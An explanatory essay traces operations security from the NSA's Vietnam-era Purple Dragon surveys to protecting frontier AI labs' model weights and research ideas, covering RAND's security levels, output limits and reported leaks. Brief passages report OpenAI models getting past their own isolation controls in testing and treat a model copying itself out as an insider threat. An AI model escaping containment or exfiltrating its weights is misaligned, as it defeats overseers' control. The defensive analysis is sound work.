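# Operational security and the protection of frontier AI labs and model weights

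## What is operations security, and how did it reach AI labs?

Operations security (OPSEC) is a process for finding and controlling the small, often unclassified signs from which an adversary can infer plans or capabilities. The United States military developed it during the Vietnam War, and in 1988 the US government required every agency with sensitive national security work to adopt it. Frontier labs, the companies and projects that develop the most capable AI models of their time, now face the same problem. They hold trained models and research ideas that rivals and foreign governments want, and outsiders can see much of what they do.

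Operations security grew out of a suspicion that the enemy in Vietnam knew about American air raids in advance. Between January and September 1966, the United States lost 228 fixed-wing combat and support aircraft on missions against North Vietnam, according to the *PURPLE DRAGON* section of a Cold War history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. The losses worried President Lyndon Johnson, and the bombing was achieving less than planners had expected. Ground troops who swept the target areas found fewer enemy losses than they should have, according to Stephen J. Kelley's NSA monograph *PURPLE DRAGON* (1993). Either American intelligence about the targets was poor, or the enemy knew the bombers were coming.

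NSA analysts already had evidence of advance warning. They had noticed an odd Morse character in the radio traffic of Chinese forces in North Vietnam and, on a hunch, compared the messages containing it with the schedule of raids. The messages matched 80 to 90 percent of missions over the country's northeast, and they stopped when the bombing paused in the winter of 1965–66. When their branch chief briefed General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Wheeler hit the desk and shouted, "We've been penetrated."

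The counterintelligence half of the investigating committee blamed spies, the obvious explanation, but found no good way to stop them. The communications specialists on the committee blamed American radio traffic instead, and they had a method for checking this.

### The Purple Dragon surveys

The first survey, under the cover name Purple Dragon, ran from December 1966 to April 1967. It covered three operations: Rolling Thunder (fighter-bomber raids on North Vietnam), Arc Light (B-52 strikes, mainly in South Vietnam) and Blue Springs (unmanned photographic flights over North Vietnam and China). According to Maneki's *Remembering the Lessons of the Vietnam War*, teams interviewed everyone connected with an operation, then watched the missions, and then the supporting work, such as logistics. They aimed to "put ourselves in the position of the adversary" and follow each mission from conception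 to completion, because they assumed the enemy might learn as much from a trivial detail as from a major one.

By design, the teams reported to the operations staff, not to intelligence or the inspectorate. Boak (1981) explains in *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, a set of lectures to NSA recruits, that units would have banded together against anyone who seemed to be policing them.

The team got its clearest result from the drone missions. Aircraft from Bien Hoa, in the south, launched the drones, and helicopters from Da Nang recovered them. The two bases coordinated over a radio link with a weak code, sometimes a week ahead. Using traffic analysis, the study of message patterns rather than content, the team predicted eighteen of twenty-four missions from that link alone, without needing to break the code. The command installed a secure teletype within a week of learning of the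 problem, and the share of drones that came back rose from 35 to 70 percent by November 1967 (the NSA history prints 1977, evidently an error).

The size of that improvement is uncertain. Boak puts the recovery rate in late 1966 at about 50 percent, and notes that the drones had also become more manoeuvrable and that American jamming of enemy radar had increased. Losses rose again after a few months. The team traced the new leak to the launch aircraft's radio call signs, which never changed. New call signs helped for a few weeks, and encrypted voice radios then reduced losses for good. By the end of the programme the enemy was shooting down one or two drones a year, down from two or three a week.

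The B-52s flying Arc Light missions crossed civil airspace, so air traffic centres in Manila and Saigon published their routes, altitudes and expected refuelling times hours in advance as notices to other pilots. Strategic Air Command cut detail from the notices and delayed their release. The US command in Saigon also stopped warning villagers in the target areas and declared some areas free-fire zones, which put civilians at greater risk. In December 1966, two North Vietnamese stations broadcast alerts for 34 percent of B-52 strikes, on average eight and a half hours ahead. By April 1967, they broadcast alerts for 5 percent, with less than half an hour's notice. These figures cover only the two stations that the NSA had identified, so warnings may also have gone out by other routes.

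Rolling Thunder barely improved. Its orders went to 120 organisations, many of which issued further messages that an eavesdropper could link to a take-off, and some escort aircraft used distinctive call signs. The military shortened the distribution list and changed some of the call signs. But the enemy got much of its warning after the planes were in the air, where radar could detect them, and the command never varied take-off times, refuelling points and approach routes enough to confuse the enemy. The enemy was still issuing regular alerts in the spring of 1968, a year after the survey ended.

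Gains usually faded elsewhere too. When the Americans closed one source, the North Vietnamese looked for another, and they had the staff to do it. In December 1969 US soldiers captured most of an eavesdropping unit near Saigon, with some 2,000 documents. Analysts concluded that 4,000 to 5,000 people were listening to American and allied communications in South Vietnam. The best earlier estimate had been 300. There were also many spies, but Purple Dragon could never show that they were the dominant source. According to Boak, insecure communications were the main source in two-thirds of the cases Purple Dragon investigated.

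### Indicators and the five steps

Signs other than radio also gave operations away. Boak mentions soldiers crowding the base shop before they moved out and hospital ships waiting off a beach before a landing. A captured North Vietnamese lieutenant colonel listed supply movements, extra patrols and the arrival of certain reconnaissance aircraft, and said the time since the last American operation in an area was a fair guide to the next.

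The OPSEC term for such a sign is an indicator, an observable fact that is harmless alone but helps an adversary infer something secret when combined with others. The idea is older than the term. A US Energy Department page, *Origin of OPSEC*, quotes George Washington's advice that "even minutiae should have a place in our collection", since trivial details can lead to a valuable conclusion when combined with more important facts.

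This is where OPSEC parts company with classification and computer security. Classification marks information as secret and limits who may see it. Computer security keeps intruders out of machines. Both can work perfectly while an outsider works out the secret from a shipping schedule. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 298* (1988), which President Ronald Reagan signed that January, accordingly defined OPSEC as the protection of "generally unclassified evidence" of sensitive activity, and treated it as a complement to other kinds of security. It also gave the process five steps. The Interagency OPSEC Support Staff, in *The National OPSEC Program* (1990), explained them for other agencies:

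1. Identify critical information, the few facts whose loss would damage the mission.
2. Analyse threats: who the adversaries are, what each wants to know, and what each can collect.
3. Analyse vulnerabilities by going through the activity in order, as the adversary would see it, and picking out what someone could observe or piece together.
4. Assess risk by weighing the damage from a leak, and the probability that an adversary will collect and use the information, against the cost of preventing it.
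5. Apply countermeasures, which may be a change of procedure, ordinary security or outright deception.

In practice the steps overlap, and the cycle starts again once the countermeasures are in place. The person responsible for the mission makes the final decision, because sometimes no affordable protection exists and they must either accept the leak or cancel the operation.

The threat step is easy to skip. Outside Vietnam, many US military survey teams had no definite enemy in mind, so they logged possible lapses without asking whether anyone could exploit them or would want to.

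Risk is harder to assess, and Boak admits that it is rarely possible to put a value on secrecy. As a rough guide, he cites a study of 167 battles in which Barton Whaley of Yale found that forces that achieved surprise inflicted an average of 14.5 casualties for each one they suffered, compared with 1.7 for forces that did not. With the extreme cases removed, the ratios were still better than five to one with surprise and about one to one without it. Boak concedes that the comparison is flawed, because Whaley thought deception was a better way to achieve surprise than secrecy.

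### An illustrative case: a lab prepares a training run

The Interagency OPSEC Support Staff considered operations security equally suited to research and development. It also observed that the easiest indicators to reach are usually in support work such as budgeting, logistics and maintenance. AI labs do a great deal of this work.

Suppose a lab plans to begin its largest training run in March. The critical information is the run's date, its site, the amount of computing power and the new technique it will test. One adversary is a rival company, which reads whatever is public and wants to time its own release. Another is a foreign intelligence service, which can watch sites and recruit people. It wants to know when a valuable new model will exist and which building will hold it.

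The lab then considers what an outsider could observe. Its recruiters are advertising for engineers who have worked on unusually large computer clusters. A utility has filed a contract to power a new site. Hardware staff keep flying to the same small airport. At a conference, a researcher declines to discuss a topic he or she spoke about freely a year ago.

Each of these signs has an innocent explanation, but together they are much stronger evidence. Suppose an analyst begins with a 5 percent chance that a big run is about to start, which is odds of 1 to 19, and each sign is three times as likely to appear if a run is coming as if it is not. One sign raises the chance to about 14 percent. Four signs multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, and odds of 81 to 19 mean a chance of 81 percent. The true figure would be lower, because the calculation treats the signs as independent, and a lab that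 is merely growing will also hire, travel and buy power all at once.

When it assesses risk, the lab might decide that a leak of the date would do little harm, while a leak of the site or the technique would do a lot. Some countermeasures are easy. The lab can word its job advertisements generally and run them all year, vary travel arrangements, and have speakers rehearse awkward questions so that they don't give away the new technique by suddenly going quiet. If it cannot lawfully keep the power contract out of public records, it accepts that indicator and works on the others. Vaguer advertisements will bring in fewer of the right applicants, and somebody senior has to decide whether the added secrecy is worth that.

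### Weights, insights and plans

OPSEC has traditionally protected plans like these. A lab also has two technical assets to protect, and the effects of theft are very different for each.

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable hardware can run the model without paying for the training and without the owner's limits on its use. The weights are stored as a large file. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. A lab can track every copy of the file, restrict who can open it, encrypt it and watch for large transfers out of the building. These protections rely mostly on computer security, physical security and staff vetting. OPSEC plays a smaller part by making it harder to learn where the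 file is and who has access to it.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to train. It may fit in a sentence. Researchers remember insights, discuss them over dinner and take them to their next employer, and network monitoring will not detect any of this. Even a partial leak can be useful, because learning only that one approach worked, or that an expensive one failed, could save a competitor months. The recipient still needs skilled people and a lot of computing power to turn an insight into a model, whereas stolen weights are ready to use. But an insight can improve every model the recipient trains afterwards, while stolen weights provide a single model that will become outdated.

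Encrypting a disk does little to protect an idea that forty people know. The defences here are closer to the ones Purple Dragon recommended: shorter distribution lists, care about what staff publish or say in public, and compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the part they need. These restrictions slow research, which depends on people sharing what they learn. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the labs were barely trying to protect such ideas.

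### Security enters AI safety writing

People in AI safety circles were worried about theft before that. In 2019 Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser published a post urging people concerned with global catastrophes to consider careers in information security. In 2022 *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, by Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim, made the case for information security at AI developers in particular. Ladish was then on the security team at Anthropic, a frontier lab, and Heim worked at GovAI, a research group on AI governance, but both wrote in a personal capacity.

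They argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could cause human extinction if its developers were careless. They expected states and companies to compete for AGI, and some to try to steal what they could not build. A theft could put a dangerous system in the hands of someone less cautious than its maker. Good security would make theft harder and also ease the pressure to race.

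They thought the task would take an extraordinary effort because an attacker can reach so many parts of a modern AI system. They considered people generally the weakest part. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, each presumably with a laptop and some access to the model. Their work also relied on cloud servers, outside suppliers and an operating system whose core alone runs to more than 20 million lines of code.

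Ladish and Heim point out that a state will spy on AI labs if it thinks AGI matters strategically, even if it is wrong, and that the danger is smaller if states take no interest. They expected interest to grow anyway as the labs produced things that armies and intelligence services could use, such as automated propaganda or coding tools.

Their evidence was indirect, because none of it involved the theft of an AI model. They cited Pegasus, spyware that gave governments full control of a target's iPhone, and two much cheaper intrusions, at Twitter in 2020 and later at the chipmaker Nvidia, which were probably or possibly the work of teenagers. These cases show that well-funded technology companies could fail to stop attackers far weaker than a state.

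The post is mostly about keeping intruders out, and it has little on indicators. It comes closest to OPSEC when it adds the labs' suppliers and governance researchers to the list of targets, since these researchers may know something about systems in development without working on them. For immediate action, it recommends ordinary measures: up-to-date devices, strong login checks, staff training and background checks.

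One commenter, who had worked at two of the largest technology companies, doubted that any lab could defend itself against a state without a state's help. The commenter thought a truly secure system would need hardware and software made in-house, and every change to it would need approval from more people than the worst-case number of moles. The commenter called this very costly. RAND, a US research organisation, later tried to describe what such protection would involve, using a scale of five security levels.

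## What would it take to stop a state from stealing a model's weights?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), by Sella Nevo and five colleagues, sets out RAND's scale of security levels. They judged that no lab could yet protect a model from the most determined state operations, and that labs would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. They reached this view by classifying attackers, listing the ways into a lab, and asking experts which attackers could use each one.

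### Why RAND starts with the weights

A lab has many things worth stealing, including source code, training data and research ideas. RAND concentrates on the weights because they bring together everything expensive about a model. It cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense, and RAND put the cost of running the model afterwards at less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief also needs the architecture (the structure of the network), but might be able to work it out from the weights.

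Weights are also easier to guard than most of a lab's other secrets. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an engineer can memorize a description of its architecture. Many staff have to know the architecture, but few need to read the whole weight file, even if they use the model all day. Training data often comes from public websites anyway. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a later study, covers research ideas.

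The scale does not cover open-weight models, since guarding one copy of a file is pointless when anyone can download it. For the same reason, nobody can undo a leak. RAND counted at least one case by early 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

### From attackers to defences

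The study included interviews with 32 experts, according to its methods chapter (the conclusion says 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in security, and six were government security specialists.

RAND sorts attackers by operational capacity (OC), which combines money, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access. The scale runs from amateurs at OC1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at OC5, and each class can do everything the classes below it can. One government may appear in two classes. Its standard operations count as OC4, and a leading state can run more than a hundred of these a year. The few operations it cares about most count as OC5.

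RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. Attackers can run their own code on a lab's machines, steal login details, break the system that controls access, or bypass it by finding a less protected copy. Some attacks are specific to AI, such as training an imitation on a model's answers. Others involve tapping isolated networks, breaking into buildings, compromising suppliers, or bribing and blackmailing staff. Most have precedents. The breach of the password manager LastPass, for example, began with outdated media software on an employee's personal computer. RAND included an attack without a public precedent only if several experts vouched for secret precedents, or if most of those who commented thought it new but likely.

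For every attack, the experts estimated how likely a single operation by each class of attacker would be to succeed, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). An operation succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if reaching them takes further steps. The scores assume that the target is an average technology company with only SL1 protection, plus whatever defence the attack is designed to beat, so a 5 does not mean that the attack would succeed against a well-defended lab. Even an attack with a low score may be likely to succeed eventually, because attackers can try again. If one attempt has a 10 percent chance of success (an illustrative figure), the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 65 percent.

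A defence is first required at the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 on the attack it counters. For example, if an attack scores 1 for OC1 to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, defending against it is required at SL4 and SL5. Eight of the 38 attacks fit this general pattern, with a score of 1 for everyone below OC4, and a company used to dealing with criminals may never have considered them.

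Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, so the scores are rough averages of opinion, and RAND adjusted the levels over several rounds of consultation rather than applying the rule mechanically. RAND also warned that the scores may be too low. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and a state that has already built its tools can reuse them cheaply.

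### The five levels

Each level includes everything required at the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and skilled hackers who try targets at random | Basic encryption, multifactor login, commercial security products |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Central storage of weights on a few monitored servers; outside security tests |
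| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Insider-threat programme; narrow interfaces to the weights; two independent security layers |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | Output limits built into hardware; confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | Fully isolated network; very few trusted suppliers; eight independent layers |

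A system at SL1 to SL4 is defined as one that "can likely thwart" its attackers, while a system at SL5, the highest level, is defined as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

SL2 already includes central storage because a lab cannot monitor copies it has lost track of. But SL2 does not defend against hostile employees, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a lab at this level. SL3 addresses this risk by letting fewer people reach the weights and limiting what each can do. For instance, a researcher might query the model through a small program with no function for copying the weights. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The same measures help against an outsider who has taken over an employee's account.

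At SL4, the lab stops trusting software at critical points, because a state may hold many zero-days, flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. The important restrictions have to be in the hardware. Confidential computing, for example, keeps weights encrypted or isolated even while a chip is using them, so an intruder who controls the surrounding computer still cannot read them. RAND also recommends that labs vet their investors and put preventing leaks ahead of other goals.

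SL5 cuts the weights off from the outside world, except for copies in production use, and even approved staff cannot take large amounts of data out of the room. Engineers may not plug in an outside device, even to repair a critical system. RAND judged this level unattainable in 2024, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. It recommended developing tamper-resistant devices for running AI models, like those that banks use to guard encryption keys. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) was still discussing how broadly similar hardware could help secure weights.

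The growing number of layers improves security a great deal if the layers are independent. If an attacker has a 30 percent chance of getting through any one layer, the chance of getting through two is 9 percent, through four about 0.8 percent, and through eight less than 1 in 10,000. In practice, layers often share a weakness. Eight layers that one administrator can switch off are effectively one layer. Layers also protect only the route they are on, so excellent network security doesn't help if someone left a second copy of the weights on a forgotten server it doesn't cover.

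### Limiting how much data can leave

Output limits can slow a theft even after other digital defences have failed. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes from it, whatever the method of attack.

If hardware limits outgoing data to 1 megabyte a second, for example, a one-terabyte weight file takes about 12 days to leave. At 10 kilobytes a second, it takes a little over three years. By then the lab has had a long time to notice, and the model is probably obsolete. Real times could be shorter, because a thief may be able to compress the weights (*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, 2026). A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

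But the model's answers to customers have to leave too. Ten kilobytes a second is roughly 1,700 words a second, which is plenty for a research team, but a million customers receiving ten words a second each would need about 60 megabytes a second. At that rate, a terabyte could leave in under five hours. The lab could divide the traffic among many sites, each with its own limit, but it would then have more copies of the weights to guard.

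RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate use. Others thought they were ineffective and couldn't be imposed without severely harming legitimate use. The arithmetic suggests that how practical the limits are depends heavily on what the model is for, since a strict limit is far less disruptive when only the lab's own researchers use the model.

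Compression may also make limits more workable for public services. Text generally compresses better than weights do, so a lab that compresses its models' answers can set a lower limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that the most capable model could send only very short answers to a weaker one, which would write the full text for the customer.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued only over details at SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, in which case the higher levels slow down research for little benefit. Others said no system could ever be a significant obstacle to an OC5 operation. If they are right, a lab should assume that a sufficiently determined state will get any model the lab builds.

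Public evidence cannot show what it would take to stop a state, because the relevant operations are secret. The experts agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about states. They disagreed especially about access to large numbers of zero-days and about attacks that recover secrets from the signals equipment gives off. RAND's scale is therefore less well supported at its upper levels, which are the ones that matter for stopping a state.

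Experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a lab must reduce the number aggressively, perhaps to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worth the cost. RAND thinks narrow interfaces can ease this conflict by letting many people use a model while very few can access the weights directly. The experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, although RAND noted that it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

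### What has changed since 2024

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants labs to be able to reach SL5, the top security level, by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) sets out the first draft requirements. It assumes an attacking operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, though being listed does not imply endorsement.

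Under the draft, a lab's entire high-security network has no outside connections. Within it, the machines that handle the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each confined to one building and running only tested and signed code. Each enclave physically limits how much data can leave, and staff have to move anything larger on encrypted disks. This might rule out training a model across several distant sites.

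RAND assumed that customers need constant online access to a model. Thiergart and colleagues plan mainly for a lab that is close to automating its own AI research. Such a lab may get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it would lose less by isolating that model.

Several obstacles are outside a lab's control. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attack by a state. Nvidia's Blackwell processors still depend on the host computer's CPU for some of their protection, and commercial chipmakers do not design such protections to resist physical attack. New buildings and chips take years, so Thiergart and colleagues' draft focuses on requirements that labs would have to start on now.

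Attackers have also become more capable. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes how AI lets them attack more targets, faster and with fewer resources. Its cases include two Chinese undergraduates whose automated system produced more than a dozen potential zero-days in a month, according to the security news site CyberScoop.

This affects RAND's scale, which requires four layers at SL4 partly because attackers have access to large numbers of zero-days. RAND said its scores reflected what was feasible at the time and might change substantially. If small groups can now find many such flaws, some defences would move down to SL3 or below under RAND's own rule, and a lab that meets the 2024 version of SL3 may no longer stop the attackers that level was meant to stop. One case is weak evidence, since a potential flaw may turn out to be unusable.

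Defenders can use the same tools. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have an advantage, though it may be short-lived. It also discloses that, during security tests, OpenAI's own models got past the controls meant to isolate them. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat, but leave specific defences against it to later drafts.

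The law requires much less than SL5. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to specify which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing, a threat level close to OC3. OpenAI wants governments to go further and require developers to secure the systems they control.

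### How well protected were the labs in December 2026?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has since examined both labs' security, told the newspaper that neither fully met SL3.

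Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The complaint is reasonable, because the scale depends heavily on internal arrangements that an outsider cannot easily check, such as how many people can reach the weights and whether two security layers are independent. An outside review may be unable to tell a lab at SL3 from one just below it.

Anthropic conceded in its August 2026 risk report that no frontier developer can currently stop sophisticated insiders, or states using new chains of zero-days. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary for security specialists, summarises the relevant appendix. Anthropic designed its protections to stop cybercriminals, activist hackers and corporate spies, and it puts those insiders and states out of scope. The company lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing bandwidth and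 two-person approval for access to weights, but the public version blacks out caveats on six of them.

Anthropic also expects protecting its weights to get harder. It is adding computing sites run by providers whose security varies, and attackers' abilities are growing faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as Anthropic closes off other ways of getting unrestricted use of its models.

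Anthropic's intended protection resembles SL3, except against insiders. RAND's OC3 includes insider threats such as disgruntled employees. In an earlier policy, Anthropic promised controls only against "basic insider risk" and excluded sophisticated or state-backed insiders. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes that policy and argues that the company probably did not meet even this standard. Anthropic's revised policy names SL4 in its industry-wide recommendations, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

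Rosen said better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can see, as Mehta reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Those steps could slow the development of new models. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments with the labs. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the labs could do much more and "should frankly be required to". The labs have started to recruit from US intelligence agencies, as Constantin found in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026), which should help them meet SL4's requirement for security staff who have dealt with such agencies before.

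There is less public evidence about OpenAI. It consists mainly of the leaked rating, Rosen's judgement and Anthropic's statement about the whole industry. Anthropic is not well placed to know how a competitor guards its weights.

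## Can an AI lab keep its research ideas secret?

A lab can probably hide the details of a new technique for a while. It is much less likely to hide that the technique works, because it wants to sell models built with it. Leopold Aschenbrenner complained that American labs were hardly trying to keep their ideas secret in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

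### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs

Aschenbrenner thought that AGI might be three or four years away and that stealing it would become the top priority of every intelligence agency. He argued that labs would have to protect model weights against states by then, but that they had to protect their algorithmic insights, which he calls "algorithmic secrets", years earlier. He thought losing GPT-4's weights in 2024 would do little harm, but the labs were already developing the techniques that would lead to AGI.

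He had in mind techniques for getting past what he called the "data wall". Labs had improved their models largely by training bigger ones on more text from the internet, and they were running out of text. He thought more computing power alone would not solve this problem. He expected the solution to come from methods such as reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, or from data that models generate themselves. If American labs kept the solution secret, he thought, Chinese labs would be stuck.

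Aschenbrenner did not think AI labs were keeping much secret. He said that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important ideas, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. By his account, staff kept material on cloud services that were easy to hack and talked about their work at parties in San Francisco, and anyone could look through the office windows. He also said that a Chinese lab could offer $100 million to a researcher who knew all the secrets.

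This account comes from one former insider and gives few specifics, but at least one incident supports it. CryptoSlate, citing the New York Times, reported that an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its AI designs from staff discussions, but no code. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023, according to Digital Trends. It did not tell the public or the FBI, because the intruder had taken no customer or partner data and, OpenAI believed, was an individual without foreign ties. Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo calling for better protection against China. OpenAI later dismissed him, and says the memo was not the reason.

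Aschenbrenner still thought labs could protect their ideas. Many people may know the general idea behind a breakthrough, but he estimated that only dozens at a given lab need the key details. A lab can vet those people, separate them from other teams and monitor them closely. He compared the labs to quantitative trading firms, which make money from secret mathematical strategies. Several people at these firms told him they could destroy their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor, yet the firms keep their edge.

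The comparison is encouraging, but trading firms can protect their secrets more easily than AI labs can. They often pay departing staff to stay away from competitors for months, while California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally refuses to enforce noncompete agreements. Trading firms also don't sell a product that rivals can query at length. Even so, they sometimes lose secrets, or believe they do. In April 2024 Jane Street, the firm Aschenbrenner gives as his example, sued two former traders and their new employer over a strategy it said they had taken. The parties settled that December.

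Aschenbrenner thought that copying the trading firms would protect a lab against ordinary industrial espionage, but not against a state that had made AGI its priority. To resist such a state, he thought labs would need the government, which can run intensive background checks, threaten leakers with prison and draw on the NSA's knowledge of state attacks. Researchers would work in secure government-style rooms, and data centres would have no connection to outside networks. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal AGI weights even after a crash security programme by private companies. He believed that China had not yet understood the importance of AGI, and that this gave labs time to tighten security in stages.

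### How much is a lead in ideas worth?

Aschenbrenner estimated that a lab with the secrets could match a lab without them that had a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger.

The figure depends on how fast algorithms improve. He assumes that they cut the computing power needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2. RAND cites an analysis of language models from 2012 to 2023 which found that the requirement halved about every eight months. That is a factor of 2^(12/8) a year, or about 2.8. The two rates give similar values for a lead:

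| Length of lead | Value at Aschenbrenner's rate | Value at RAND's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times the computing power | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | 3.2 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 years | 10 times | 8 times |
| 4 years | 100 times | 64 times |

A tenfold edge therefore takes about two years to build, and a hundredfold edge takes four years at Aschenbrenner's rate or nearly four and a half at RAND's. The tenfold edge is plausible if American labs are years ahead, as he expected. For a hundredfold edge, they would have to keep practically every improvement secret from 2024 until AGI arrived on his timetable. He also expects gains beyond this trend, which would shorten the time needed.

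The table also assumes that the rival discovers nothing. If the rival makes progress at half the leader's rate, a two-year lead is worth about three times the computing power, not ten. Much of the historical improvement came when labs published their ideas and built on each other's, so progress may be slower now that each lab has to rediscover what the others know.

Aschenbrenner guessed that American export controls on chips raised the cost of computing for Chinese labs about threefold. A leak of a year's worth of ideas would cancel that effect, even if the ideas gave only a threefold advantage. RAND points out that a thief without the chips and engineers to use an idea could still sell it to someone who has them.

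### Did the breakthroughs leak to China?

Aschenbrenner predicted that the labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months, a window that closed in June 2026. He did not define a key breakthrough or explain how anyone would recognise a leak, so it is hard to tell whether he was right. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are probably the best test, because they depend on reinforcement learning, one of the methods he expected to get past the data wall.

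OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November, and in January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1 with its weights and a paper describing how it was made. R1 was competitive with leading American models on several benchmarks. A Chinese lab therefore had the technique within four months of o1's preview and seven months of Aschenbrenner's forecast. He had feared this outcome, but it does not show that any theft took place.

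The release of o1 revealed the main idea behind it. Users could see that the model took time to think, and OpenAI announced that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, so competitors knew which approach was worth trying. RAND uses the concept of reasoning models as its example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer.

DeepSeek had also been working on the problem before o1 or Aschenbrenner's essay came out. In February 2024, it published a reinforcement learning method for mathematical reasoning, which it later used to train R1. This is good evidence of independent discovery, although DeepSeek could have had outside help with the details.

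Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, may have provided some of that help. It passes on some of the original model's abilities without revealing how the developer trained that model. RAND attributes DeepSeek's success partly to distillation from reasoning models, but a lab can distil its own models as well as other labs'. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the accusations are true, those labs broke the rules and got something valuable through the product itself, which vetting staff and covering the office windows would not have prevented.

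Ideas that spread through hiring are harder to trace. Researchers who change jobs may legally use most of their experience, and an outsider cannot tell how much of the new employer's progress came from it.

No public evidence shows that DeepSeek stole the method behind o1, but theft remains possible. Successful spies have no reason to reveal a theft, and the public did not hear about the 2023 break-in at OpenAI until July 2024. Outsiders also cannot count the breakthroughs that stayed secret. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, thought China was already downloading all American AI research every night, but he called this his own assumption. The public evidence indicates that important ideas reach China quickly. In the best-documented case, publication, observation and independent work, perhaps with some distillation, are enough to explain this.

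### What insiders and intruders have reached

The clearest proven theft, which Aschenbrenner mentions, was by Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied thousands of pages of confidential documents in 2022 and 2023. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Justice Department. The documents covered the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, knowledge that helps a company train large models, but did not include the weights of any model. Aschenbrenner thought Google's AI lab might have the best security of any AI lab, but it was still vulnerable to an employee with legitimate access.

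Security researchers carried out two break-ins in the autumn of 2026. Hacktron, a company that uses AI to test software, wanted to see whether it could get into a frontier lab. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that Hacktron, with help from Anthropic's Claude, reached an internal OpenAI code repository less than 72 hours after it began investigating a software flaw. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* describes narrower access, to an employee's ChatGPT account and to data on where OpenAI kept its source code. The researchers avoided looking at sensitive material and proposed a harmless change to prove they had got in. OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after their first report.

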